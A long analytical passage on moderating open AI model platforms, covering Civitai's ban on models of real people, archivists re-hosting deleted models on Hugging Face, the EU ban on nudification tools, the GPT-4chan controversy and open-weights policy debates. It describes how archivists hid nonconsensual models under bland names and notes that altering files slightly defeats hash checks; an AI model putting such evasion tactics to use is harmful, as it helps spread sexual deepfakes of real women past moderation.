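*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) explains why a moderator can't judge a model just by looking at it, as they usually can with a picture. A model is partly content, because it can reproduce some of what it learned. GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1 percent of its training data. A model can also imitate a voice or an artist's style without reproducing any particular recording or picture. The host often can't see the training data, so it may not discover what a model contains until many people have used it.

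A model is also a tool, and a host could judge it by what its developer intended, how people have used it, or what it makes possible. A LoRA of an actress, for example, could pass the first test and fail the other two. The stated purpose is the easiest for moderators to check, but the uploader writes it. To learn how people use a model, moderators need evidence from outside their site. If they judged by possible use alone, they would have to remove nearly every capable image model.

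Under Civitai's 2023 rules, according to Gorwa and Veale, a human reviewed new pictures from a model only if its uploader had marked it as representing a real person or a minor. Uploaders who wanted to make abuse images were unlikely to mark their models and trigger that review.

### What a host can do

A host can restrict a model without deleting it. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) lists the steps the company considers when users flag a model as high risk. It can show the model less often in feeds and lists of popular models, ask the owner to control who gets access or to make the model private, or disable access itself. Owners can also add a "Not For All Audiences" label, which puts a warning in front of the page. Visitors can click through the warning or turn such warnings off permanently, so the label helps them avoid images they don't want to see but doesn't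 protect the people depicted.

Gorwa and Veale expect that making a model harder to access will stop some casual users, but this does little once someone has downloaded it. Some model owners on Hugging Face require contact details before a download. The company does not verify these details, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that the requirement may be "friction theatre". When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a language model trained on an extremist forum, its staff said they had found no way of restricting access that would ensure the model was used only for research.

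Hugging Face could moderate more than it does. Its 2023 rules restricted sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Forensics used a plain request to ask the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site to undress a woman, and seven did so, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Only 3 percent of the tools AI Forensics audited had any moderation. These tools run on Hugging Face's cloud service, which the company controls, rather than on users' home computers, which it doesn't.

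GitHub acted faster when a program had an obvious purpose. DeepNude, released in 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creator withdrew it after an outcry, but others reconstructed the model and posted copies on GitHub, which removed them after users complained. By August 2023 GitHub's rules prohibited content "associated with sexual exploitation or abuse". Gorwa and Veale point out that this vague phrase leaves open whether a program counts as abusive because of what it can make. They still found several copies of DeepNude on the site that autumn.

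Users can also make a host back down. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed code that demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers objected because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub consulted them on a new policy and adopted a narrower rule than it had drafted, aimed at cases where attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware.

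### Civitai and the card companies

Civitai had almost no moderation when it opened in late 2022, and its staff had copied its terms of service from a standard hosting agreement. Some hobbyists wanted more moderation. One complained on Reddit that the site had been "overrun by horny teenage boys" and that some models showed girls who looked underage.

When Civitai introduced stricter rules in 2023, another user described spending an hour "downloading all the celebrities" in case the site deleted those models. This user defended the models as fan art and feared that the rules would lead to further restrictions. In April 2024, a year before its largest deletion of models, Civitai began offering private storage, called Vault, and promised that users would keep their favourite models even if the site deleted them.

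Suppliers had already put pressure on Civitai. OctoML stopped doing business with the site after an investigation by 404 Media. Civitai also began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, but reporters could still generate sexual images of other celebrities.

The payment companies had more influence. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes in April 2025 under pressure from payment processors. The site kept models of real people but made them harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from them.

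These concessions were not enough. On 19 May Civitai announced that it would pause card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. After that date nobody could start a membership or buy Buzz, the currency users spend to generate pictures.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, then banned all models and pictures of real people, both private individuals and celebrities, including innocent images such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai said that specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks, and that it had to finish within the week. It also mentioned the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against non-consensual intimate images that President Trump had signed that week. Neither law prohibited such fan art, so the payment companies were probably the reason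 the ban was so broad.

Civitai removed the models but did not change its view of them. It reminded users that it had often defended the models' value, and said it had to comply to stay open to the general public and keep paying creators. It hoped to restore some of them once it could verify consent. It also looked for other ways to get paid, and Decrypt's *Civitai Turns to Crypto After Credit Card Processor Ban* reports that it began accepting eight cryptocurrencies.

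The next pressure came from Stability AI, which licensed the models. In *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai told users that Stability AI would prohibit sexually explicit images from 31 July. Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its own picture generator the day before. Stability AI could get results quickly because Civitai, unlike a home user, was an identifiable company running the models in public.

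In *Beyond the Peak* (2025), one user tried to measure the effect of the April rules by comparing the first four days of July with the same days in the previous four months, and found that users published 12 percent fewer generated pictures. The drop is weak evidence about the rules, because those four days include an American holiday and the site lost card payments after the rules were introduced and before July. The count also can't show whether users gave up or went to another site.

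### Where the models went

Many of the models that Civitai removed reappeared on Hugging Face. Civitai's users began organising an archive on Discord in early May, before the company announced the full ban. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing their files, and the archivists used it to save as much as they could. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face. That was about a tenth of the total, since Civitai had deleted at least 50,000. Others may have survived on other sites or on people's own computers.

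The archivists hid the copies by giving them names such as "Test model", so a search on Hugging Face for an actress would not find them. They also built a separate website where users could enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the copy. This effort shows that they had not accepted the ban. Wagner and Cetinic, whose data the reporter used, conclude that such models can "migrate rather than disappear".

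But the move probably reduced casual use, because someone who wanted a model of a particular woman could no longer find it on Civitai and had to know that the archive existed. 404 Media had predicted in May that the ban would hamper the making of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily". That may well have been right for people who lost interest when Civitai's page disappeared, though nobody has counted them.

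Civitai identifies each file by a hash, a code calculated from the file's contents that stays the same if someone renames the file. The archive used these hashes to help people find deleted models, and Hugging Face could use them to find and remove the copies. An uploader could defeat this check by altering the file slightly, but would have to do so for every model.

It is less clear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. In August 2023 the site restricted any content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, which would cover nearly all of these models. In the July 2025 policy, 404 Media found a ban on sexual content created without consent, but nothing that explicitly banned models of real people. This left much the same gap as Civitai's earlier rule on suggestive pictures. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about whether it would moderate the models.

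Other creators moved to Tensor.Art, a commercial site much like Civitai. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025. Like Civitai, Tensor.Art blamed payment processors, but it called the restrictions temporary.

Payment companies can therefore keep pressuring creators who move from one commercial site to another, but they have much less influence over volunteers who give files away. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a service launched in 2023 where users exchange models directly, with no central host to moderate them. Removing models from convenient websites may leave the remaining users in places where nobody enforces rules, much as the face-swapping leaders had feared.

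### Should payment companies decide?

Civitai's users have a reasonable complaint about who made this decision. A handful of companies handle most card payments, so a website that loses their approval has few alternatives. These companies can also impose rules much broader than the law. Outside AI, 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* describes how Fansly, a site for selling pictures and videos to subscribers, effectively banned furries, who enjoy animal characters with human traits. Fansly said payment processors classified some furry material as "simulated bestiality", although most furries condemn bestiality.

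Enforcement is also inconsistent. Stripe had a clear policy against adult services, but 404 Media found that it processed payments for Civitai and another site where people made AI pornography, even as it cut off WishTender, a gift site popular with dominatrixes. Creators could not tell from the written policy what Stripe would allow.

GitHub offers a better example of how to handle disputes. In October 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, after a copyright complaint from the American recording industry. After protests and legal advice, it restored the program and set aside $1 million to help other developers contest similar complaints. Civitai's announcement included no way for creators of harmless models to appeal.

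Hosts can also overreach. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let people make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing, citing the underlying software's licence, which forbade religious and political activities. Hugging Face later said the rights holder had requested the removal, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials were involved. The case shows how a software licence can suppress political satire that would be legal in many countries.

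The case for payment companies acting is strongest for sexual images of real people. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the major payment companies to stop serving sellers of deepfake pornography and of tools for making it, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), so some of this pressure came at the request of public officials. Hawkins and colleagues found that Civitai had let people request the removal of their own likeness, but a woman first had to discover that somebody had made a model of her. Reporters and researchers had criticised the site for years without getting it to ban models of real people altogether.

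That history makes it hard to argue that payment companies should never intervene. Users have a much stronger argument against the removal of drawings, fan art and legal fetish content, where no real person needs protection. Payment companies could limit the damage by publishing precise rules, acting on evidence about particular sellers and allowing appeals.

### Which people the law reaches

Some older laws can already apply to people who make or distribute models. British law on child abuse images covers "pseudo-photographs", which are computer-made images that look like photographs, and data that someone can convert into them. Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that a generative model could meet this definition under some conditions. The English law on intimate images of adults applies to a picture that appears to show the victim, and it is much less certain when a model that could make such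 a picture would count as one.

The EU's new ban deals with tools directly. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provisions, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. They concern AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. Providers may not offer a system intended for either purpose. They also may not offer a general system if:

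- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works;
- users can produce it without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it.

The EU has thus combined two of the tests that Gorwa and Veale describe, intended use and possible use. A developer can't escape the ban just by writing "for fan art" on the download page. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

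Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish digital-rights site, that the AI Act usually exempts open-source software from many duties, but not from this ban. Alexandersson argues that someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion or makes a LoRA to undress people counts as a provider. Whether someone who only shares a model's weights also counts is less clear, because the ban applies to AI systems and the weights are only one part of a system.

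| Who | Does the EU ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Seller of an undressing app | Yes |
| Publisher of a general image service | Yes, if it easily produces the forbidden material and lacks adequate safeguards |
| Maker of a LoRA for undressing people | Probably |
| Someone who shares only general-purpose weights | Unclear |
| Website that hosts other people's models | Unclear, though other EU rules can require removal |
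| Private person who makes such images at home | Doubtful |

Alexandersson believes the ban also covers private users. But the provisions Jarovsky quotes apply to a "deployer" who uses a system for the forbidden purpose, and the original AI Act's definition of "deployer" excluded purely personal, non-professional use. National criminal law may still apply to private users.

ComfyUI, which has no content filter of its own, is a difficult case. A regulator might treat a user's choice of models and add-ons as significant technical modification, or might decide that loading a popular workflow takes no technical effort. Developers may get a clearer answer from the Commission's draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

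Stan reports AI Forensics' argument that the ban will miss the tools on Hugging Face because they aren't apps. That seems too pessimistic about the people who publish those tools, since a ready-made tool that undresses a woman in response to one plain request fits the description of a system without adequate safeguards, even if it isn't called an app. Hugging Face's liability is harder to determine. Under EU law, a host generally becomes liable for illegal content only if it knows about the content and fails to remove it quickly. Gorwa and Veale, writing before the ban, noted that regulators could order a host to take a model down even if the AI Act did not treat the host as the model's developer.

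The penalties matter most to companies. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000. An anonymous hobbyist who gives away a LoRA may be hard even to identify.

Since the same day, providers whose generative systems were on the EU market before August 2026 have also had to mark their output as AI-made in a machine-readable form. Where this duty applies to an open-source program, the kind of watermark that InvokeAI offered as an option could become a default.

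The first reports suggest that the EU ban has had little immediate effect on undressing services. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December. The Commission is asking Google, Apple and Meta how these services reach users through their platforms, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). If the companies remove the services from app stores and search results, fewer people will come across them, although some will probably return under other names. The developers of general image tools will be a better test of whether the law changes conduct, because many never set out to make undressing software but have left filters to the user.

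## How are outside safety advocates received?

Some outside safety advocates ask open-source communities to fix a fault or offer them a tool, while others want developers to follow a norm or want limits on what people can publish. Fixes and tools can be welcome. Image hobbyists adopted the safetensors file format within weeks, and the Hugging Face ethicist who joined the Diffusers dispute, like the users, wanted something better than black squares. Requests to limit publication have caused much more trouble, and the best documented early case concerns a language model called GPT-4chan.

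### A model trained on 4chan

On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about GPT-4chan. He had made the model by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open language model, on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where racist and antisemitic abuse is common. He then had bots use the model to post on the board while posing as people. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022). Kilcher published the model on Hugging Face but not the bots' code. Its model card warned that the model would very likely produce hate speech and advised against using it in the real world without strict limits.

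Critics raised objections on the model's discussion page. KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, accepted that someone might train and test such a model, but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, wanted Hugging Face to restrict access. Oakden-Rayner argued that no ethics board would let researchers expose teenagers to generated abuse without their knowledge, and that medicine already had a way to share risky material. Applicants for some medical datasets must describe their research and sign an agreement, and one dataset also requires them to take a course in research ethics.

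Kilcher replied that the page only stored the model and was the wrong place to discuss the experiment. He also challenged Oakden-Rayner to name "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that people couldn't cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a database of swear words. A participant called meg disagreed about the venue: "The model is open; so too is the discussion around it."

Kilcher was right to compare his model with what people already had, since a release adds risk only if it makes something easier. But he was asking for proof of harm within days of publishing the model. Kurenkov likens this to giving away a malware toolkit and calling it harmless because nobody has reported an attack yet. He also points out that Kilcher had done much of the work for a would-be harasser by explaining the method, training the model and supplying code to run it on a server. Kilcher conceded that the effect was "never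 exactly zero" but doubted it was significant, because most websites require an account and even 4chan had blocked him.

Neither side had measured the effect. One critic in the discussion tried the public demonstration four times, got offensive or bizarre text three times, and estimated that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Four attempts are far too few to support that estimate, although a model trained on that board would obviously write a lot of abuse.

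Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate". But after much internal debate, the company had decided to keep the model, provided that its model card carried clear warnings and visitors couldn't run it on the page. Delangue thought the model could help researchers understand how such data affects a model and perhaps remove the effects.

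He also mentioned that the model had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. This was a poor reason to keep it. Kurenkov explains that all the models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions because they had learned popular errors. A model that forgot some of those errors and answered more randomly would score higher without knowing anything more.

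Delangue told the critics that Hugging Face was building a feature to "gate" risky models, which would require people to request access. Several users answered that the company should take the model down until the feature was ready. Instead, the company rushed the feature out, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon disabled access altogether. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. In the same discussion, the user Aspie96 linked to a copy on the Internet Archive, and another user was glad to have got the model running "before the arbiters of morality pruned it".

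Hugging Face went further than the restriction Oakden-Rayner had requested, but too late to stop the copies. Kilcher had contacted the company before he published the model, and one of its employees later wrote that it should probably have asked him to wait. A short delay would have inconvenienced Kilcher little and achieved more than any access restriction could after 1,400 downloads.

### The open letter and the backlash

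On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, from universities and companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories wanted AI researchers to adopt a norm of speaking out against clearly irresponsible conduct. They accepted that someone could have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but they objected to the secret posting on 4chan.

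Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* described a letter against a single independent researcher as smelling of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". The signatories did far outnumber the researcher, Kilcher. Kurenkov, who signed the letter, had already worried that Kilcher and his fans would feel he was being "canceled" and stop listening. But Kilcher had publicised the experiment himself to a large audience, and the signatories asked for no penalty beyond censure.

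Oakden-Rayner was treated much worse, receiving transphobic and other hateful messages after criticising the project on Twitter. Kilcher condemned the messages. Other people defended Kilcher without abusing anyone. One thanked him for raising awareness, and another hoped that independent researchers wouldn't be "bullied and silenced by the 'safety people'".

Kurenkov's impression was that users of Reddit's machine learning forum and of Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, generally responded well to the project, while those on Hugging Face and LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI risk, were mostly critical. He did not count comments, but as a critic he had no reason to exaggerate Kilcher's support, so the first two forums, both large and technical, probably did favor Kilcher.

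GPT-4chan is a poor guide to how ordinary maintainers treat safety researchers, because provoking those researchers was part of the entertainment. Kurenkov read the project's text channel on Discord and found that its members had partly expected AI ethics researchers to object, but had not discussed possible harms. Kilcher later joked that these researchers were angry because he had "Rick rolled" them (tricked them for a laugh). Fortune (2022) reports a more serious defence, that the project had started a discussion about how people interact with bots. The project did start that discussion, but most of the people taking part were angry about the project.

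### Openness as a safety measure

Some people who take safety seriously also resist limits on publication. In October 2023, as governments prepared for an AI safety summit in Britain, the nonprofit Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated an open letter that gathered 1,821 signatures. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* concedes that people can abuse open models or deploy them badly, but argues that this is equally true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

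The statement's signatories included executives at Mistral and Meta, which publish open-weight models, as well as people with no obvious stake in the matter, such as the journalist Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The signatories admitted that they disagreed about how developers should release and manage open models, so the statement rejects secrecy more firmly than it endorses any release policy.

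At least four of them had also signed the GPT-4chan letter: Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Blake Richards of McGill and Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI. A person can consistently defend the right to publish models and condemn a particular stunt. The "open-source people" and "safety people" therefore overlapped, although arguments on Twitter suggested they were separate camps.

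As with open-source code, scrutiny helps more with harm caused by how a model is built than with harm caused by how people use it. Public access may help researchers build detectors and study misuse, but it also gives the model to the people misusing it.

In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, sent another letter to the American government, asking for "great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

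The argument soon moved to legislation with California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic misuse and be able to shut their models down. Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer, and they feared liability for what strangers built with their models. Wiener amended the bill to limit the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control and to make anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. Many opponents were still dissatisfied, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

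The bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, so it would have placed no direct duty on hobbyists. But hobbyists depend on large companies to publish the models they fine-tune, and a company worried about liability might stop publishing them.

### The American dispute of 2026

In July 2026, reports that American officials might restrict companies' use of Chinese open-weight models set off a larger dispute. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter coordinated by Microsoft, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, and OpenAI was among the later ones, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

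Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the dispute with early scepticism about open-source software in the 1980s and warned against "premature restrictions", according to Fortune (2026). The letter argues that closed models aren't inherently safe, since attackers can breach them and customers can misuse them. The version that Microsoft hosts calls for targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, but opposes sweeping restrictions on the techniques involved.

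The early signatories included chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators and venture funds, many of which make money when customers run models on their own or rented hardware. These companies were defending a market, so their signatures are weak evidence of volunteer maintainers' views. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, had the opposite commercial interest, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

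Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement on the company's website and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes his reasons for opposing a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. He thought a ban would miss the people he worried about, who were unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses, and would shield American AI companies from competition.

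Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei still disagreed with the industry letter's claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders over attackers. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports to authoritarian governments, action against large-scale copying of advanced models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His position is milder than a ban but stricter than the status quo, because a mandatory test could keep a model from being published if failing it had consequences.

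Independent researchers had their own reason to oppose a ban, because people who study safety need models they can modify and inspect. The research on uncensored models, for example, depended on downloading them and comparing them with their originals. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

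### Irreversible release and concentrated power

The best argument for restricting the release of a model's weights is that nobody can undo it, so the company can no longer cut off someone who misuses them. Amodei made this case to Congress three years before Krikorian (2026) answered it in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* Krikorian, writing on behalf of Mozilla as its chief technology officer, argues that the power to revoke access exists only in a company's contract with its customers, and that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Most companies that publish powerful open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also beyond the US government's reach.

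The second point is strong, because a national rule can't do much about a model published abroad. The first is less convincing, because publishing the weights removes an obstacle for criminals. If the best model for a crime is available only through a company's service, a criminal has to become a customer, and the company can refuse or report them.

Opponents of restrictions have an equally serious worry about concentrated power. If only the largest laboratories can afford to meet the rules, everyone else will depend on a few companies whose systems they can't inspect. Krikorian says that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4 percent of the money. He argues that the loudest safety arguments came just as models became cheap enough to threaten the income of companies selling closed ones, though he adds that this is "not evidence of a conspiracy". The safety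 arguments may be correct even if they serve those companies' interests, and Mozilla has its own interest in the debate because it promotes open software.

Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, an open-source program for building websites, is closer to an ordinary maintainer than the heads of AI companies are. In *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), he supports publication by default but calls irreversibility the strongest argument against it. He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that:

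- the release would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people already have;
- blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, and would not just move access to another country or website.

Buytaert defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. A government could not use his test to stop an image model over sexual deepfakes. He would address such harms by giving developers, distributors, product builders and users duties based on what each controls. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met his threshold for catastrophe, but he thought one eventually would.

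In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, researchers at the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argue for putting more of the burden on developers. They value open models for research and for people who couldn't otherwise afford the technology. They want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in the riskiest fields, perhaps access only for verified users. They compare verified access to the restrictions on medical databases, much as Oakden-Rayner did in the argument over GPT-4chan.

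Özcan and colleagues give OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example. OpenAI delayed the release, fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and published it after concluding that it posed no substantially greater danger than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues don't think OpenAI's method is enough either, because it measures each model against "a moving target".

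This is the main disagreement between them and Buytaert. He compares a new model with what is already available, since blocking a model that adds no danger achieves nothing. But if each release is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can grow large. A fixed limit would prevent that among developers who obeyed it. It would do much less if others ignored it, which is the problem Buytaert's second condition is meant to address.

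### What the Columbia Convening found

Some advocates asked what developers needed to make open systems safer, rather than whether to release models. Mozilla and Columbia brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and officials in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. They included staff from Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mistral, as well as Google DeepMind and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies. Rob Reich, who had helped circulate the GPT-4chan letter, took part as an adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

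The proceedings *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) concentrate on accidents and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and exclude sophisticated attacks. That scope was sensible for a group interested in open tools, because an optional filter is most likely to work against someone who can't or won't remove it.

In the proceedings, François and colleagues found large gaps in child safety. Many tools recognise abuse images by comparing their hashes with those of known material, so they miss newly generated pictures. Developers also often need permission to use these tools. Laws against possessing such images make it hard to share data for training and testing, and no open benchmark tested a model specifically for child safety. François and colleagues slightly overstate the gap in filters, since their own list includes one of the few open tools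 that examine new pictures, built by the AI Horde, a volunteer network.

Filters for other content were mostly designed for English-language chatbots. Developers who use a closed model through a company's service usually get some filtering with it, but those who use an open model must find and combine separate tools, which often duplicate each other or don't work together. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024), a summary of the meeting, also lists high costs, missing expertise and fragmented benchmarks as barriers.

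François and colleagues also acknowledge that filters inconvenience users by slowing a system down, taking up memory and blocking harmless material. Filters can also be biased. Early versions of Google's Perspective filter, for example, rated comments containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay" as more toxic. The proceedings recommend adjusting a filter's threshold to balance its errors and propose a standard way of documenting filters so that developers can compare them.

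Users of image generators had run into several of the same problems since 2022, including high memory use and false alarms, and Rando and colleagues had already asked developers to publish their filters' weaknesses. When safety specialists and people who switch filters off describe the same defects, better engineering should win over some of those people, though not the ones who reject any restriction on their own computers.

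A volunteer with better tools also needs a reason to protect strangers. François and colleagues observe that reputational risk is often a key motive for adding safety measures where regulation is unsettled. That risk may motivate a company with a brand, but a person who publishes a model anonymously has little reputation to lose.

Columbia and Mozilla later launched ROOST, a project that builds and maintains open safety tools. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models developed with ROOST's input that judge text against a policy the developer writes. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model, which addresses the complaint that filters are hard to customise. But the models are large for filters, and they can't replace Stable Diffusion's old image filter because they only process text. Their release is evidence that a big laboratory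 and a nonprofit will cooperate on open safety tools, but not that small projects have adopted them.

### Request, employer or evidence?

The evidence on hostility toward advocates is mostly anecdotal, but it suggests that what they ask for matters more than who they are. Oakden-Rayner, a doctor, asked for limited access and received abuse. Db0, who founded the AI Horde and gave the software away, also faced long attacks after adding a single filter. Yet hobbyists readily adopted Hugging Face's safer file format, although it came from a company. People who wanted to restrict something were attacked even when they had no commercial motive or belonged to the community.

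An advocate's employer seems to affect the kind of criticism they receive more than the amount. Critics suspected Anthropic of protecting its profits, which nobody could sensibly say of Oakden-Rayner. Kilcher's defenders complained that inexperienced outsiders were telling an expert what to do. Neither complaint was about whether the proposed restriction would work.

Evidence has had some effect on the people who run platforms. Hugging Face changed its mind about GPT-4chan after critics explained that disabling the demonstration on the model's page did not prevent automated posting, which was the danger. The users who copied the model objected to the restriction itself, so proof of harm might not have persuaded them.

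People who demand evidence may sincerely want it, or they may be trying to end the conversation. Kilcher asked for a concrete example of harm but never said what level of risk would have persuaded him to limit access. Buytaert said in advance what would change his mind, so a safety advocate knows what to try to prove.
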